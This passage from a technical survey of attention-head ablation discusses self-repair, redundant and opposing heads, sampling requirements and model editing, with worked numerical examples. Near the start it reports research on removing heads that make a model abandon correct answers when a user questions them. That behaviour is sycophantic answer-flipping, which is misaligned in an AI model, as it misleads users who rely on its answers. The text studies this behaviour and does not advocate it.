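| Heads removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Top 5 | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |

The list of heads was fixed in advance, and removing them worked on new facts, which is the kind of evidence required for claim (c). The gain disappeared when more heads were removed, which suggests that only a few of them contribute to the unwanted changes. In a separate experiment, removing random heads gradually lowered the share of "yes" answers, so the increase is probably not a general effect of damaging the model.

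Removing the five heads might just make the model say "yes" more often. To check this, Singha Roy and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation, so that "no" became the right reply, and the model still said "no" every time. The test was easy, however, because the model had also recognised all the inserted errors before any heads were removed. Results on other question sets were mixed. Removing the heads made the model stand by more of its correct answers on easy questions but fewer on a mathematics benchmark, and it also stood by slightly more of its wrong answers. The test also covered only five facts, although each had 80 prompts.

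This fragility differs from the kind Kim and colleagues measured. The disturbance was a user's question rather than an ablation, and removing heads made the answers more stable instead of flipping them. Singha Roy and colleagues also chose the heads by where they attend, not by their effect on the prediction. To connect the two kinds of fragility, an experimenter could compute criticality scores for the "yes" or "no" token and check whether the same five heads rank near the top across different facts.

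## Compensation, redundancy and opposing heads

If removing a head leaves a prediction unchanged, the head may not have contributed to it, another head may have carried the same information, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. Researchers use the term self-repair for compensation by later components within the same forward pass. Some heads reduce the leading token's advantage, so removing them makes the prediction more secure.

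### Self-repair step by step

A head affects the output by two routes. The vector it adds to the residual stream stays there until the end, where the unembedding matrix turns it into a contribution to each logit. This is the head's *direct effect*. Later layers also take the vector as input, which changes what they add to the stream. Experimenters measure the *total effect*, which combines both routes, by removing the head and letting the later layers recompute.

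Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In Rushing and Nanda's example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed. The logit falls by only 0.2, so later components make up the other 0.3. If it fell by more than 0.5, later components would have done worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

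The same arithmetic applies to the logit margin, which decides whether a prediction flips. Suppose "garden" leads "bedroom" by 0.5, and one head directly contributes 0.7 to that lead. If the later layers' outputs stayed the same, removing the head would put "bedroom" ahead by 0.2. If the later layers instead restore 0.4, "garden" still leads by 0.2 and the prediction doesn't flip. A count of flips would show no effect, even though the head's direct contribution was larger than the whole lead.

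### The first findings

Rushing and Nanda report that researchers first saw self-repair in the heads GPT-2 uses to identify an indirect object, where backup heads made up for the loss of others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then looked for it in a model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the top token and by the damage from ablating the layer.

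The researchers expected ablating a layer to have a larger effect than the layer's own direct effect, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also break later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though the compensation was only partial. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so no parts of it had been randomly removed during training.

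McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For one model, Pythia-1B, they did this on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly, even for the same head on different tokens. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the correct token ended up with a higher logit than before. An average rate of repair therefore can't be used to correct the result for a single token.

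They identified two mechanisms. The first involves neurons in the later MLPs that partly erase what earlier components wrote. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "garden" and a later MLP subtracts 0.8 in response. Without the head, the MLP might subtract only 0.2, so the logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2.0. The drop is smaller because the MLP cancels less, not because a backup has taken over.

The second mechanism is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that depends on the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with no other component reading its output, Rushing and Nanda derive

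$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

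The part of self-repair that comes from the final normalisation can't prevent a flip, because normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged (ignoring constant terms). But it can mislead an experimenter who tracks a single logit instead of the sign of the margin. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit through normalisation alone, even though the head had been supporting that token.

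In the fragility test, self-repair can come only from the masked layer's own MLP and the layers above it, because removing a head leaves the other heads in its layer unchanged. Criticality scores and flip rates both measure total effects, so they include any repair. This makes them suitable for predicting which ablations will cause a flip, but a head that normally supplies the answer can rank low because later layers compensate well for its removal.

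An experimenter could look for such cases by fixing the outputs of the later layers at their original values and removing the head again. If the token flips only when those layers are fixed, they had been compensating for the removal. This check is incomplete for the layer that Kim and colleagues studied, because heads that far below the output probably act mostly through later layers, and fixing those layers also blocks this indirect effect.

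### Backups spread across the model

Self-repair requires later components to change what they do after an ablation, whereas a redundant backup was already contributing the same information beforehand. Two results from 2026 show how much removing a few heads can understate what attention does.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of several models into communities using only their weights. Two heads are closely linked if one writes in the directions of the residual stream that the other reads. Wang then tested the community that contained most of the known induction heads. The model saw 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure was how much easier the copy was to predict than the original. Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and recorded the share of this advantage that was lost:

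| Model (heads in the community) | Five induction heads removed | Community without those heads | Whole community | Random heads from outside, same number as the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (30) | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium (47) | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large (184) | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M (32) | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
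| Pythia-160m (25) | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B (443) | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the copy became harder to predict than the original. The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from GPT-2-medium, where removing the five induction heads increases the loss by 4.7 points when the rest of the community is intact, but by 18.0 points (from 75.4 to 93.4) when the rest has been removed. Removing only those five heads would therefore make them seem almost unimportant.

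The evidence from the other models is more mixed. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads did almost as much damage as ablating the five induction heads, and Wang treats this model as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, so it is not a small group. The five induction heads were those whose attention best fitted the copying pattern, and a larger model may have more than five such heads. In that case, the small effect in GPT-2-medium would come from duplicate heads and not from later layers changing their behaviour. Wang's experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

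Wang split the GPT-2 community further. Removing one head that attends to the previous token lowered performance by 1.9%, and removing 24 other members lowered it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 lowered it by 72.9%, nearly five times the sum. The 13.5% drop means little on its own, since removing one of five random sets of the same size caused a 36.1% drop. But the 72.9% drop is far larger than that from any random set of 25 heads, none of which exceeded 3.5%.

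These communities span many layers, but Kim and colleagues remove heads from only one, so backup heads in other layers stay active throughout their test. A token that never flips could still depend on a few heads spread across different layers.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from partly corrupted input. They describe this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. They trained a small transformer with ten layers of eight heads and no MLPs to continue number sequences, using only clean sequences. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros and disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time.

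| Numbers corrupted | Accuracy, all heads working | Accuracy, all eight heads of one layer disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.225 |

The figures in the last column are averages over the ten layers, but no single layer in the first row can be essential. If disabling one layer had reduced accuracy to zero and disabling the others had changed nothing, the average would be about 0.85.

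Garg and Beck explain the result by following the information through the model. They restored clean values at individual positions. In the first layer, restoring the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as restoring the others. After three or four layers, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the end almost everything depended on the final position. The residual stream gradually accumulated what the model needed, so no single layer's heads were essential. The shift between positions also appeared in language models with up to 32 billion parameters, but Garg and Beck disabled heads only in the small model.

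This is weaker evidence about ablation for two reasons. Garg and Beck disabled a head by making it attend equally to all earlier positions, so it still passed on an average of the text. They had also trained their model with dropout, so some tolerance of missing parts is less surprising than in the model where McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect, which was trained without dropout.

### When either head is enough, and when both are needed

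The effect of redundancy on the criticality scores can be calculated. In a simple example, a token's prediction depends only on heads A and B, each head is off with probability 0.15, and each masked pass scores 1 if the prediction flips and 0 if it doesn't. Kim and colleagues use divergence instead, but the logic is the same.

If either head alone is enough, removing one matters only in the 15% of passes where the other is also off, so each head has a criticality of 0.15.

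Now suppose the prediction needs both heads. For example, A might mark which sentences are about John while B marks the most recent sentence, and a later MLP might need both marks to pick out "garden". When A is off, the prediction always flips. When A is on, it flips only if B is off, which happens 15% of the time. Each head therefore has a criticality of $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$.

| What the prediction requires | Criticality of A | Criticality of B | Flip if only A is removed? | Flip if A and B are removed? |
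|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0.15 | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Both heads | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Head A alone | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

If a prediction needs both head A and head B, ablating only one of them can make that head look solely responsible. A and B have the same true score, so noise determines which ranks first. Removing the top-ranked head flips the prediction, and the token then appears to depend on that head alone. Removing only the second-ranked head would reveal the mistake, because the prediction would flip again.

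If either of two heads is enough to preserve the predicted token, removing one head never flips it but removing both always does. This could help explain why the flip rate on CoQA doubles from 16% to 33% between one head and two, a rise too steep for the toy model of interchangeable heads. But two heads with separate effects can produce the same pattern. If each contributes 0.4 to a margin of 0.5, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged and removing both flips it, although neither head is a backup for the other.

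The changes in margin distinguish these cases. Let $\Delta m_A$, $\Delta m_B$ and $\Delta m_{AB}$ be the changes after removing A, B and both. The interaction is

$$I = \Delta m_{AB} - \Delta m_A - \Delta m_B$$

| Invented case | $\Delta m_A$ | $\Delta m_B$ | $\Delta m_{AB}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Both heads are needed | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
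| Separate effects | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

A negative interaction indicates compensation, but it doesn't identify its source. Head B may have been carrying the same information all along, or later layers may be able to repair one loss but not two.

### How many passes it takes to see every pair

The masked passes can reveal a redundant pair only if both heads are off in the same pass. Kim and colleagues chose the number of passes so that each head would probably be off at least once. The same rule extends to pairs. Two given heads are both off with probability $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and a layer of 32 heads contains 496 pairs. To keep the chance of missing any pair to at most 5%, the number of passes $S$ must satisfy

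$$S \ge \frac{\ln(496/0.05)}{-\ln(1-0.0225)} \approx 405$$

The 300 passes used for the ranking fall slightly short of this, missing about half a pair out of 496 on average. Low precision is a bigger problem, because a typical pair is off together in only about seven of the passes.

The 40 passes used for the uncertainty score miss far more, about 200 of the 496 pairs. A token that depends on one redundant pair would therefore have an MI of zero about 40% of the time, and it would score as robust. Covering every set of three heads would take about 3,400 passes. Removing each pair directly is still feasible and avoids the sampling.

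### Opposing heads and the fall on BabiQA

An opposing head lowers the leading token's score relative to a rival, so removing it increases the margin between them. Michel and colleagues found such heads in their translation model in 2019. Some opposing heads also contribute to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda cite research that partly explains GPT-2's backup behaviour by copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers favour. Removing the heads that favour the token leaves less to suppress, so the suppressing head lowers the score by less.

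Because criticality does not depend on the direction of a change, a token's top heads can include opposing heads. Opposing heads could explain why the flip rate on BabiQA fell from 42% with eight heads removed to 31% with sixteen removed.

The fall could be partly chance. If the two rates came from separate samples of 200 tokens, the difference of 11 points would have a standard error of 4.8 points and a p-value of about 0.02. If they came from the same tokens, significance depends on how many tokens flipped in both conditions, and ten would be enough if this were the only comparison. But the fall stands out among 16 steps between neighbouring columns of the flip-rate table. After a correction for 16 comparisons, at least 46 of the 62 tokens that flipped at sixteen heads would need to have flipped in the other condition too. An overlap that large is plausible, but Kim and colleagues do not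 report the overlap. It would need to be larger still if flips cluster within answers.

If the fall is real, opposing heads could cause it because the ranking would tend to place them below supporting heads. Suppose the average prediction gives "garden" 0.90 and "bedroom" 0.10. Removing a head that adds 1 to the margin changes this to 0.77 and 0.23, a divergence of 0.074 nats. Removing a head that subtracts 1 changes it to 0.96 and 0.04, a divergence of 0.026 nats. The two heads have equal effects on the margin, but removing the supporting head produces almost three times the divergence, so it would rank higher. Removing the first eight heads would therefore mostly take away support for "garden", and removing the next eight would mostly take away opposition to it.

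This bias disappears when two tokens are tied, so it should be strongest for tokens with fairly large margins. The BabiQA group probably has more of these tokens than the other groups, because it covers almost the top fifth of the MI ranking. That would be consistent with a fall only on BabiQA, but Kim and colleagues do not report the margins.

General damage is another possible cause. A layer missing eight heads may send a distorted signal that favours the wrong room, while a layer missing half its heads may send a signal so weak that the later layers rely on what the lower layers wrote, which may favour the original answer. Removing more heads also did less damage in Wang's experiment on Pythia-160m. Removing the community without its three induction heads destroyed 92.1% of the copying advantage, but removing the whole community destroyed only 86.2%.

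Kim and colleagues did not test what caused the fall. An experimenter could remove the top eight heads along with only those of the next eight that oppose the leading token, then repeat this with the same number of heads that don't oppose it. Opposing heads are the likely cause if predictions return only in the first case, while general damage is more likely if they return equally often in both.

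### What a flip shows, and what no flip shows

If ablating a set of heads flips the top token, the model needed something in that set to keep the original token first, given the other heads and the value that replaced the removed outputs. Some heads in the set may not have mattered. If ablating eight heads flips a token, the experimenter can restore them one at a time, ablating a head again only if restoring it undoes the flip. This takes eight more runs and leaves a set of ablated heads that are all necessary for the flip. There may be more than one such set, and the one the experimenter finds can depend on the order of restoration.

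If removing a head does not flip the prediction, this shows only that the remaining components were enough to keep the token first. The head may have been idle, or another head may have compensated for its loss. It may also have opposed the leading token, or supported it by less than the token's margin over the runner-up. Comparing the margin before and after removal identifies these last two cases, and removing heads in pairs can reveal a backup in the same layer.

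This affects how to interpret the low-MI tokens, which almost never flipped. Redundant heads may protect some of them, as Kim and colleagues propose, but others may have no pathway through this layer at all. For example, the second half of a familiar name may follow so directly from the first that the lower layers have already determined it. Both kinds are robust to head removal, but only the first is evidence of redundancy among heads.

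### Needing a head, storing information and editing

Even a flip that clearly depends on one head doesn't show where the information behind the prediction comes from. A head that copies "garden" from the story to the last position is necessary for the answer, but the information comes from the story. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction for TriviaQA, attributing its high flip rates to heads that extract facts stored in MLPs.

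The head also isn't necessarily the best place to change the model's behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores internal values one place at a time, to find the layers that seemed to hold a fact. They had then edited the MLP weights in those layers. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing result for a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer was best for editing it. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. Tracing results were somewhat more closely related to editing success in one variant of the task, but even there the layer itself was a far better predictor.

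*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) later qualified this result by comparing ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question took a different form, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Localisation can therefore help with editing if it identifies the right mechanism, but ablation measures a head's effect on the output, which was the less useful criterion.

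Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch examined the reverse inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places inside a model could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located at the site of the edit.

None of these studies edited the critical heads of fragile tokens. Testing whether such edits make fragile answers more reliable would require comparing them with edits of the same size to random heads and to MLPs. The comparison should include new wordings of the question and count how many answers become correct as well as how many become stable, since an edit could also make a wrong answer harder to change.
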